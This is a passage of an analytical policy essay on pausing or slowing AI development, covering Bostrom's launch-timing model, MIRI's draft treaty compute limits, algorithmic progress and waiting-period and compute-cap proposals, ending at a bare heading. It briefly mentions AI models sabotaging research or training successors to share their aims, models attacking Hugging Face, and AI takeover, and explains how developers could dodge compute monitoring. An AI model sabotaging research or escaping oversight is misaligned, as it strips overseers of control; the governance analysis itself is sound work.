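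Counting future generations reverses the conclusion. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* cites Bostrom's 2003 finding that a delay of more than ten million years could be justified if it cut existential risk by one percentage point. At that rate, a one-year delay would need to cut the risk by only a ten-millionth of a percentage point. *The standard case for delaying AI* objects that not all future value would be lost if AI wiped out humanity, because AI systems could then build their own civilization. But that is reassuring only if those systems have lives worth living, which nobody knows how to establish, and if people are willing to be replaced by them.

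Delay cannot break even unless it reduces the risk from superintelligence. If it raises that risk, for example by shifting the work to less careful developers, people lose both the cures and some safety. Delay also has to reduce the risk by more if superintelligence would eliminate other dangers. If war and pandemics carry a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction that superintelligence would eliminate, a one-year delay has to reduce the risk from superintelligence by about 0.85 percentage points to break even.

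The interests of young and old also conflict, which the average does not show. In a rich country, roughly one 80-year-old in twenty dies within a year, compared with about one 25-year-old in a thousand. If they consider only their own survival, the 80-year-old should accept a year's delay if it cuts the risk by at least five percentage points, while the 25-year-old needs a cut of only a tenth of a point. Bostrom adds that giving priority to the worst off, who include many of the old, sick and poor, would favour a shorter delay.

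### Bostrom's model of the best launch date

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, people can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years on average, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97%. This threshold only considers life expectancy, and Bostrom does not recommend taking such a high risk.

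His next version allows for waiting. People face a constant yearly risk of death until the launch, while safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting makes sense as long as the next year's fall in risk outweighs the next year's deaths. The table gives some of the waiting times that maximize life expectancy.

| Yearly cut in risk from safety research | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
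|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits come when research moves at a moderate speed, because very fast research soon makes further waiting unnecessary and very slow research gives people little to wait for. Bostrom also considers a preference for benefits that come sooner, a better quality of life after the launch, and an aversion to gambling with one's life. These change most of the waits only moderately, but they change some completely. For example, if the risk is 50% and research cannot reduce it, a 3% yearly discount on future life changes the answer from "launch now" to "never". Binder's *A simple model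 of AGI deployment risk* (2021), which models the same trade-off, also found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and warned that selfish actors should be willing to accept more.

Bostrom's model overstates the harm of short delays. It assumes a constant risk of death and a life expectancy of 40 more years, which means that one person in forty dies each year. The actual rate is 0.75%, less than a third of that, because most people now alive are young and will die decades from now. Using the actual rate in Bostrom's formula raises the best wait for a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress from eight months to about eleven years, or roughly nine after allowing for the ageing of people now alive. So even if only existing people count, the case for delay is much stronger than the table suggests.

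Most critics object to what the model leaves out. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, a longtime admirer of Bostrom, is dismayed that the paper sets aside future generations, which Bostrom's earlier work put first. Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should have to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom never mentions consent.

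In a comment on the paper, Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, objected that the surgery analogy ignores the patient's wishes, which may include that the world not end. Kulveit also predicted that people would quote the paper in favour of acceleration and forget its assumptions. There is some sign of this in *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, which summed up the argument as "so we should go for it", though it added that a pause might make sense at the very end. Another commenter, cousin_it, pointed to outcomes worse than death, such as a few powerful people using an obedient superintelligence to keep everyone else in permanent servitude.

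Bostrom replied that a view counting only existing people could be part of a better one, though he would not defend it as the whole truth. He thinks people's concern for their relatives roughly cancels out, since those who want more time for their children's sake may also want cures for their parents. But that does not answer Kulveit's point about wanting the world to continue, which Bostrom left for later work. Many living people care whether humanity continues after they die, so a full account of their interests would favour waiting longer than his model does.

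### Whether a halt would lead to a sudden jump

Another objection is that a halt could make the eventual transition more dangerous. If training runs stop while factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving algorithms, companies could make a very large jump in capability when the halt ends. This stored-up potential is called an overhang. Suppose better chips and methods let the same budget buy four times as much effective training each year. After a two-year halt, the same budget could buy sixteen times as much effective training as it did for the last run before the halt, and nobody would have had a chance to study the models in between.

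In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof expects capabilities to "snap back" towards their old trend after a short pause, without fully catching up. Superintelligence would still arrive later than without the pause. But progress would be unusually fast just after the pause, and if models became dangerous then, people would have less time to respond. The curves behind this argument are illustrations and do not come from data.

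The objection is strongest against a halt that covers only training runs and ends all at once. Less potential would build up if the halt also restricted chip production and research. Investors might buy fewer chips anyway if nobody could train better models on them, although companies would still want chips to run existing models. Governments could also lift the halt in stages, for example by raising a cap on training runs by a fixed factor each year. This would leave time to test each generation of models before the next.

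Lifting a halt gradually also creates a risk, because anyone who breaks the cap gains a large advantage while it stays below what chips and algorithms would allow. Cheating also becomes cheaper as the technology improves. Governments would eventually have to raise the cap faster or restrict chip factories and research directly, which felipecalerof expects to be very costly. Alexander wants to use any delay within a decade or two, before the agreement collapses or dangerous AI needs so little hardware that governments can't control it. The overhang is therefore a good reason to avoid a short halt that ends abruptly, or a very long one with no plan for using the time, but a weaker reason to reject delay altogether.

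### When a pause is worth most

A badly timed pause may not lengthen the period that matters most. felipecalerof calls this period a critical window, when models are close enough to a dangerous capability for researchers to study it properly but are not yet seriously dangerous. Suppose the window lasts while METR's time horizon grows from 40 to 160 hours, which is two doublings, or about seven months at the latest rate. A six-month pause before the window opens would delay it without lengthening it, and could shorten it if progress then sped up to make up lost ground. Halving the rate of progress within the window would make it last fourteen months.

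A late pause is also better than an early one in Bostrom's more detailed model. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and safety research reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. Once researchers have the finished system to study, they reduce the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first three and a half months and 25% a year for the following year, after which progress slows again. Pausing for 1.3 years at that point would cut the risk nearly in half, compared with about 6% for the same pause before AGI.

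He advises moving quickly to AGI and then pausing before deploying it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If people could choose the whole schedule in this scenario and the initial risk were 20%, the best plan would be to build AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Even with the pause, this plan would bring the launch forward by 3.7 years.

That advice depends on assumed rates of progress that nobody has measured. It also treats AGI as harmless until its launch, but models that OpenAI had not yet released attacked Hugging Face in July. It requires developers to pause when competition is fiercest. Bostrom estimates the leading developer's advantage at a few months, which may be too short for the pause he recommends unless its rivals stop as well.

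A delay of fixed length is also hard to justify, because nobody knows in advance how dangerous the system will be. When Bostrom adds safety tests to the same scenario, the best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Averaged over a wide range of possible starting risks, testing lengthens the wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the risk at launch from about 20% to 17%. The policy works only if those in charge are willing to act on a failed test.

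A pause closer to AGI might improve safety more per month than one today, but only if people can still impose one by then. Bostrom's model doesn't include a point after which a pause becomes impossible. Adding one would make waiting for the ideal moment riskier, so governments should start slowing development somewhat before the period in which safety research would benefit most, and keep it slow throughout that period.

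## Halting large training runs and the research behind them

Governments that agreed to a halt would have to define exactly what must stop. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits the computation used to train models. They would prefer to limit models by their abilities, but nobody can tell what a model will be able to do before it is trained. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1974 when they agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which somewhat hindered work on larger warheads.

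### The rule in MIRI's draft

Under the draft, governments would ban all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer would need approval for a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors would monitor it. Smaller runs would need no permission. The FLOP count includes reinforcement learning, fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to a task) and large automated searches for better training settings. The draft also sets out how to count low-precision operations, which chips perform faster, so that a developer could not make a run look smaller by switching to them.

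A stricter cap of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, which is any training after pretraining. This cap also covers all further training of models that existed before the agreement. Without it, a company could use reinforcement learning to keep improving a model it had already pretrained with 10²⁶ FLOP. If Mowshowitz is right about how much progress has come after pretraining, this cap matters at least as much as the main one. Negotiators would have to ensure that successive runs on the same model count together toward the cap.

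To get approval for a mid-sized run, a developer would submit its training code and an estimate of the run's size, and give officials supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing. They would check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list, since an unfamiliar technique could be a sign of forbidden research. Once training had begun, the agreement's international technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. The November 2025 draft requires explicit approval, whereas an earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, let a run go ahead if officials had not replied within 30 days.

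The draft also limits how many chips anyone can hold without supervision. Within 120 days, every cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared site that inspectors monitor. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Scher and colleagues describe all these numbers as best guesses, and officials could change them later.

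### What would stop and what could continue

The ban would cover models well below today's frontier. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³, so a developer could still train a model of that size with approval.

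Such a model would be much better than GPT-3, because methods have improved. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho notes that gpt-oss-20b was trained with about as much compute as GPT-3 but scores substantially higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

People could keep using existing models, including those far above the limit, and a hospital or law firm could adapt them. They could use 10²² FLOP for training without approval, which by the rule of thumb for training compute is enough to train DeepSeek's base model on another 45 billion tokens, or several hundred thousand books. The draft encourages work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. Officials could also allow runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for self-driving cars, medical technology or safety evaluations.

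Under a halt, companies could not train successors to their frontier models. Existing models would slowly go out of date, although they could still look up recent events online. Companies could correct some faults with post-training, but not those that required retraining a model from scratch.

### From FLOP to chips and days

One H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. Doing 10²⁴ operations would therefore take about 29,000 chip-days, for example 1,000 chips running for a month or 16 chips running for five years.

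| Size of run | Chip-days | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (monitoring begins) | 290 | 18 days | 7 hours |
| 10²³ FLOP (cap on post-training) | 2,900 | 6 months | 3 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (ban begins) | 29,000 | 5 years | 29 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (largest runs) | 2.9 million | 500 years | 8 years |

The 16-chip rule and the ban therefore fit together fairly well, because someone with the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored could not reach the ban threshold in any reasonable time. The margin is smaller if, as Scher and colleagues assume, the chips use less precise numbers and run at half their peak speed. In that case, 16 chips need about a week for 10²² FLOP and two years for 10²⁴.

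The chip rule gives much less protection against unapproved mid-sized runs. A legal cluster could reach 10²³ FLOP in ten weeks to six months without anyone noticing, so for runs of this size the approval process would depend heavily on people obeying the law.

The table also shows roughly how small a hidden cluster could be and still matter. At 2025 prices, 1,000 H100s cost about $31 million and could break the ban in a month, while 100 would need less than ten months. Inspectors would have to find clusters of this size as well as the giant data centres. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. A limit lower than 16 chips would be safer in theory but harder to enforce, and would affect more hobbyists and small laboratories.

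Developers could also get around the rule by pooling legal clusters. A hundred clusters with 16 chips each would have 1,600 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days if they could train one model together efficiently. Ordinary internet connections make this difficult because chips have to exchange a great deal of data during training. Researchers are working on distributed training methods that need less communication. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade if these methods keep improving.

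### Why a fixed limit weakens

Algorithmic progress weakens any fixed limit on training compute. If a new method achieves the same result with a third of the operations, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP using it matches a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP using the old method. Researchers call this larger figure effective compute.

Nobody knows precisely how fast this happens, and the recent estimates measure somewhat different things. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracked the falling price of running open models at a given level of performance, then removed the effect of cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated the rate of decline in the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. Ho's essay for Epoch gives a personal best guess for all stages of training. A December 2025 post from MIRI, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, measured how cheaply later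 developers can match an ability others have already reached. The newest estimate, in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), combines one figure for the efficiency of running models with three for training.

| Source | Yearly gain | Range | Years until a fixed limit allows 100 times the effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 | 5.0 |
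| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | not given | 4.2 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 2.0 |
| MIRI | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 1.5 |

MIRI's figure is the least secure. The post tracked the smallest training run that had reached each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks. The compute needed fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on the averaging method, but results for individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. A critic in the comments pointed out that developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and that newer models shift some of the compute from training to inference. The critic still forecast that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026.

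Catching up is also easier than moving ahead. Through a technique called distillation, a developer can train a small model on the output of a stronger one and get much of its ability at a fraction of the cost. Existing frontier models would still be available for this during a halt, so small training runs could approach today's frontier quickly, but distillation would not take them past it. Going further would require new methods, for which the lower estimates are probably a better guide.

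How long a fixed limit remains effective depends on the rate of progress. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a training run at the limit will be gᵗ times as effective after t years as it was at the start of the halt. The gain reaches 100-fold when t = ln 100 ÷ ln g, which is about 4.2 years with threefold annual progress and 11.4 years with 1.5-fold progress. A permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then be as effective as a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of the halt.

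Governments could lower the limits to keep pace, but not for long. With threefold annual progress, the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from 16 chips to five after one year and to two after two years. After two and a half years, a single H100 would need monitoring. With 1.5-fold annual progress, that would take nearly seven years. Scher and colleagues worry that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try.

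Averages also hide sudden jumps. The Transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, alone cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. A single discovery of that size during a halt could shorten the time the limit stays effective by almost two years, with little warning.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) is more relaxed, arguing that better methods also help large developers, so those with the most compute will stay ahead and it may be enough to govern the most advanced models at any given time. That could work for dangers that a stronger defender can contain, such as most cyberattacks. It works less well for a halt, because nobody would be allowed to train the stronger model, and it helps little if the first superintelligence is dangerous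 to everyone regardless of what others have.

### Whether progress would slow during a halt

A limit on compute might itself slow algorithmic progress. One study estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. To find out where past gains had come from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the best-known improvements from that period and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Even after adding others from the literature, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

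Most of the rest seems to come from methods that work better in larger runs. In their experiments, the Transformer was about six times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If this pattern holds, much of the measured progress came from applying a few old ideas at larger scale, which a cap on compute would prevent. A hundredfold gain over those eleven years is about 1.5-fold a year, the slower of the two cases above.

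*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also found that increased compute accounted for most of the progress at the frontier. Frontier training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period it studied, while methods shared across the industry improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. But some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same ability. Permitted runs could therefore get much better during a halt as the best existing methods spread, even without new discoveries.

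The 1.5-fold case is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Gundlach and colleagues' largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of MIRI's limit, and their conclusions about large models depend on extending the trend by five orders of magnitude. The team did not test post-training or run its own experiments on better data. Ho points out that models improved in the year before the essay without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data, and a cap on compute would not stop developers from improving their data.

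AI agents could also speed up progress. Tadepalli models what happens if AI does a growing share of AI research while the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. For progress to keep accelerating, AI has to take over new research tasks quickly enough that the remaining human work does not become a bottleneck. It also has to need less and less computing power to run, so that the same chips supply more AI labour. The first condition looks likely to hold and the second is borderline. Both held in 49% of simulations, although Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an intelligence explosion.

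A halt would create a shortage of compute for training and experiments. The model leaves out any slowdown from such a shortage, so it probably overstates the danger under a strict halt. But if governments capped training and let companies keep using thousands of agents to search for better algorithms, they could not count on even the threefold case.

### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues would restrict research into general-purpose AI that makes models much more capable or much cheaper to train. They would also restrict distributed training, the development of better ways to make AI chips, and the design of faster or more efficient chips. They include chips because more efficient hardware uses less electricity, which makes a data centre easier to hide. If another approach to AI, such as one modelled closely on the brain, began to look promising, officials could restrict that too.

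An international body with a representative from each member country would decide which restricted work to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Researchers could ask it for a ruling, and it could move the boundary as the field changed, subject to a veto by the United States or China. Countries could not fund, host, publish or teach prohibited research. An agency in each country would explain the rules to researchers, punish violations and provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries.

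The limits would also have to cover research by AI, because rules for human researchers would achieve little if a company could assign the same work to its agents. Scher and colleagues left people free to run existing models because, when they wrote the draft, it was not obvious that those models could contribute much to superintelligence. That choice is harder to defend now that agents complete many of OpenAI's shorter research tasks. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that once a model can substantially help to build a dangerous successor, governments have to monitor how people use it as well as how they train it.

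The large AI companies run their agents in data centres that would already be monitored, so inspectors would at least know where to look. Open-weight models are harder to control. Kimi K3 is too large for the 1.28 terabytes of memory in 16 H100s, so any cluster that could hold the whole model would have to be at a monitored site. But smaller models, or a compressed version of a large one, would fit on a legal unmonitored cluster. Such models could do some AI research in private, though 16 chips can run only a few copies of a large model at once.

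### The cost to science and free inquiry

Much useful research applies to specialized and general-purpose AI. A better way to adjust a network's parameters, for example, could improve both a model that predicts protein structures and a general chatbot. The draft protects research on specific applications, but many researchers who work on basic methods would have to stop or ask permission. Scher and colleagues hope the restriction will do negligible damage outside AI, but accept that it may have to be fairly broad within it.

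Safety research could also suffer. Companies developed training on human preferences partly to make models safer, and it also made them much more useful. Under a strict reading of the draft, officials might ban the next technique of this kind. That would defeat much of the purpose of a halt, which is meant to give alignment researchers time. The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, but a workable agreement would also need a quick way to approve new alignment methods.

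The threat to free speech is serious too. Officials would decide which mathematical ideas people may publish and teach, and would keep track of the people who understand them. A government could turn those powers against its critics. American law has long treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule, so it remains unsettled whether the law is constitutional.

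Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea. But they see no other way to prevent superintelligence for long, and they think superintelligence threatens freedom more than the restrictions do, since whoever controlled it could end up with unrivalled power. Their examples of past restraint include the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists voluntarily agreed to avoid some especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. In the 1990s an international centre helped former Soviet weapons scientists find peaceful work, and governments could do something similar for AI researchers.

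These precedents offer only partial reassurance. The Asilomar rules were voluntary and left most of the field open. Controls on uranium and plutonium supported nuclear secrecy, because knowledge of bomb design is of little use without those materials. AI researchers need much less equipment, and millions of people already know the basics. The US government restricted cryptography as a military technology until 1996, but could not keep the knowledge from spreading.

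The limit on compute would make the research limits easier to enforce. Many ideas that look good in small experiments fail in large ones, as one of the researchers who trained GPT-4.5 has said. A secret group with a few chips might have no way to find out whether a promising idea works at frontier scale. Most researchers would also obey the law, and few would build a career on work they could not publish or get funding for.

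The case for these restrictions is strongest for a long halt. Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research for any halt longer than a few months. That is about right if progress is tenfold a year, since a permitted run would match the largest runs from before the halt within two years. If progress is threefold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP after a two-year halt would be as effective as one of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP before it, which is still less than a tenth of the largest runs. Governments planning a short halt could begin by restricting the leading companies and their AI agents, and leave university research and teaching mostly alone.

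### How long a halt could last

The regime would be in serious trouble once someone could match today's frontier models on a cluster that nobody monitors. In a year, 16 H100s can do about 2 × 10²³ operations, a five-hundredth of the computation used in the largest runs. Methods would therefore have to become about 500 times more efficient. That would take under three years if efficiency improved tenfold each year, between five and six if it improved threefold, and about 15 if it improved 1.5-fold. A halt without research limits might last three to six years before the chip rule stopped working. Research limits that mostly held might extend that to about 15 years.

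Today's frontier models are not superintelligent, so matching them might not be enough to cause a catastrophe. If superintelligence needs ten times as much effective compute as the largest runs so far, the halt would delay it another two years with threefold annual progress, or nearly six with 1.5-fold progress. Nobody knows the true figure. A model at today's level might already be able to do enough AI research to find the remaining improvements itself.

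The draft's numbers are also a year old. With threefold to tenfold progress since November 2025, governments would now have to set the ban between 10²³ and 3 × 10²³ FLOP to get the same margin of safety. That would rule out, or nearly rule out, training a new model even of GPT-3's size. Each further year of delay would force them to choose a stricter limit or accept a shorter halt.

All of these figures assume that AI continues to improve in roughly the way it has so far. A new training method might need only a few chips. People learn language from far less text than AI models do, which is a reason to think that such methods exist. A person encounters well under a billion words by adulthood, while DeepSeek's base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would not hold up if a method that needs far less computation succeeded. Researchers could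 work on one without large clusters, so preventing it would depend almost entirely on the research limits, which are weakest against a small group with ordinary computers.

Scher and colleagues want governments to be able to continue the halt for decades if necessary, though they think even five years might reduce the risk substantially. Five years looks achievable if progress is near the low end of the estimates or the research limits work. A halt lasting decades would need the research limits to hold almost everywhere, and governments would probably have to track individual chips or stop the production of new ones.

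## Slowing development without halting it

Amodei opposes a halt but thinks companies have to slow down enough to steer. Most proposals for slowing down target the way companies use each new model to help build the next. A government could make a company wait before using a new model for this, or limit its compute for research. It could also bar the company from proceeding until its safeguards are ready, or set a level of capability that nobody may pass yet. These rules would bind only a handful of large developers, so they need far less policing than a ban on training runs that 1,000 chips could finish in a month.

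### Waiting periods

A waiting period is a required delay between finishing a new model and using it to develop more capable ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period on November 30, 2026. It applies to each new frontier model, and CEO Dario Amodei may lengthen it over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Work on alignment and security is exempt. Amodei also wants a law that requires every frontier developer to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first, and lets a qualified agency extend that period substantially.

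The waiting period is meant to spare legislators from sorting acceptable uses of AI from unacceptable ones, because every use has to wait the same number of days. The line is hard to define. Companies have long used AI for routine jobs such as writing code to filter training data, and few people object. At the other extreme is recursive self-improvement with nobody involved or able to follow what is happening, which Amodei wants to forbid. He sees a broad spectrum between the two.

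A wait before a company can use its newest AI for research delays only what that AI would contribute. Researchers can keep working with older models, and the company can keep training. If AI barely speeds up research, the wait has little effect. The AI Futures Project's Plan A counts this as an advantage, because it gives people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself less reason to object. A fixed wait also has the most effect when progress is fastest. Sixty days adds about a sixth to a development cycle that takes a year, but doubles one that takes two months.

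Besides slowing development, the wait gives staff time to test a model before it works on its successor. It also delays any opportunity for a model to sabotage research or train the next model to share its aims. If the wait is long enough, the public will have a model before the company's own researchers do, which gives everyone else some warning of what is coming. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from the summer of 2026, suggests a wait of about nine months.

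The rule's effect depends on what counts as a new model. Amodei's wording covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", and a company that improved its model slightly every week might never train one that qualified. To close this gap, the rule could limit researchers to AI that is no more capable than what the company had already trained some months earlier. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) includes this version in its definition. It also discusses extending the rule to outside users, who could otherwise do AI research with a new model as soon as it went on sale.

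The exemption for safety work is another weak point, because a company could describe research that makes models more capable as alignment research, and often it would be both. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that Anthropic draws this line for itself and that nobody outside can check whether it keeps to the 14 days. That is a fair objection to a voluntary rule, though evaluators working inside the company could check much of its compliance. The AI Futures Project expects that auditors will learn with some practice to tell from a model's activity whether it is doing AI research. The project would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

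### Caps on research compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean 2026, for the AI Futures Project) proposes capping the share of its computing power that a company may spend on making AI more capable. In the paper's example, a company starts out spending 64% of its compute on this work and 19% on serving customers. Under a cap of about 20%, the share for serving customers rises to 51%, and the shares for safety research and for detecting misuse nearly triple, to 11% each. A cap is much easier to accept than switching chips off, because the company keeps its chips and can earn more from them in the short run.

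The capped share includes experiments, data generation, training runs, and the agents that help with any of these. Agents searching for better algorithms therefore have to compete with training and experiments for the same chips, which they would not have to do if the limit applied only to training runs.

Suppose a company's total compute triples every year. Capping the research share at 15%, down from 64%, would cut research compute to less than a quarter, but growth would bring it back to its old level in about 16 months. A fixed cap therefore only delays progress, and the government would have to keep lowering the share to keep growth slow. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives from a simple model that if compute for training and experiments grows half as fast, time horizons will too. METR's latest doubling time would then lengthen from 3.6 months to 7.2.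 If total compute still tripled every year, this would require cutting the research share from 64% to 37% after one year, 21% after two and 12% after three. The calculation assumes that experiments on chips drive algorithmic progress, and it rules out the case that worries people most, a runaway in which AI improves its own software without more hardware.

Companies could get around a cap by moving research elsewhere. A developer might pay another firm to generate training data on that firm's chips, or serve a model to customers and then train the next one on the results. It might also stockpile data before the cap begins. The most common problem would probably be deciding which work counts as capabilities research. In the full version of their proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) include any work that has a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety, but they admit that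 the category is hard to define crisply and has many edge cases. They note that reports can become inaccurate without anyone intending to deceive, because each team has a reason to classify its own project as uncapped.

Companies could use compute set aside for safety research to make their models more capable instead. To discourage this, the AI Futures Project would require them to publish the code and results from that compute, with limited exceptions. A company that used it to improve its models would then fund the work alone but share the benefit with every competitor. However, the requirement might also discourage researchers from testing the company's most valuable methods, which most need testing. The Project would therefore start by setting aside a small share of compute, about 5%, and raise it only once the policy seemed to produce more safety than capability.

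The cap is part of a sequence that the Project recommends to the US government. The simplest step is a temporary pause, which the government could impose almost immediately, for example by requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving customers. It would then replace the pause with a rule that companies could tolerate for longer. This could be either a set of minimum shares, such as 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities, or the nine-month rule on which models may do AI research. The Project recommends choosing only one of these. Eventually the government would limit risk itself and let outside assessors decide whether each company was within the limit. The government might skip the pause if catastrophic capabilities still seem far enough away.

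The Project's members disagree about when to start aggressive pacing. They are confident that it makes sense once AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Some think starting now would clearly be good, and others think it would be neutral or slightly good. All of them want mild pacing now, so that governments and companies learn how to do it.

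In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose defining in advance when automated AI research becomes likely to pose severe risks. If companies passed that point, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work, or to spreading the benefits of existing models. They are not certain that slowing development is worth the drawbacks, partly because a government might do it badly, but they warn that their preferred way of doing it will be impossible without preparation.

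### How much time these measures would buy

The AI Futures Project has used its forecasting model to estimate the effect of several of these measures. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the figures for the waiting periods and for Anthropic's decision to postpone its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Larsen and Dean provide the estimate for the compute cap, which they call rough.

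| Measure | What it delays | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
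| 15% cap on research compute from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | 1 year |

The estimates for waiting periods rest on generous assumptions. They assume that the longer wait begins in January 2027, although no legislature has passed it, and applies to every incremental improvement in a model. They also assume that the 14-day wait stays in place the whole time AI is taking over AI research. A law that started later, or covered only major new models, would achieve less. Each figure is also the median of a wide range of outcomes. The benefit of making researchers wait for better AI depends heavily on how much AI speeds up their work, which METR could not determine precisely at Anthropic.

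The delay to the first milestone is about as long as a single waiting period, even though the company has to wait for every model. If models improve steadily, researchers under a 14-day rule are, on any given day, working with the AI they would otherwise have had two weeks earlier, so they run about two weeks behind. Slower research then delays the following models too, and by the second milestone the delay has roughly doubled.

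Postponing one pretraining run does much less because research goes on in the meantime. Staff and agents keep finding better methods, which the run can use when it starts. If those methods make training three times as efficient each year, a run that begins six weeks late gets about 13% more out of the same compute. The company can also use the waiting chips for experiments, or for further reinforcement learning on models it already has. Lifland thinks the forecast understates the delay a little, but a six-week postponement still gains only a few days. Anthropic postponed the run to improve security and alignment, and whether it was worthwhile depends on what the company fixed in those weeks.

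On these numbers the compute cap looks far stronger than the waiting period, partly because a 15% cap is a drastic cut and 60 days is a mild wait. A cap slows research as soon as it takes effect, and most of the time it gains comes early, while AI is still relatively weak. If a cap makes everything take three times as long, a stage that would have lasted a year gains two years, but a later and more dangerous stage that would have lasted a month gains only two months. A waiting period has little effect at first and more as development cycles shorten. elifland and romeo rate caps as equal to waiting periods or slightly better, and would combine them if politics allowed.

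None of this comes close to what the Project thinks safety requires. Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to negotiate something more durable. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international agreement. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, and Lifland reads his essay as implying that a slowdown within the United States might be enough.

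### Blocking models until safeguards catch up

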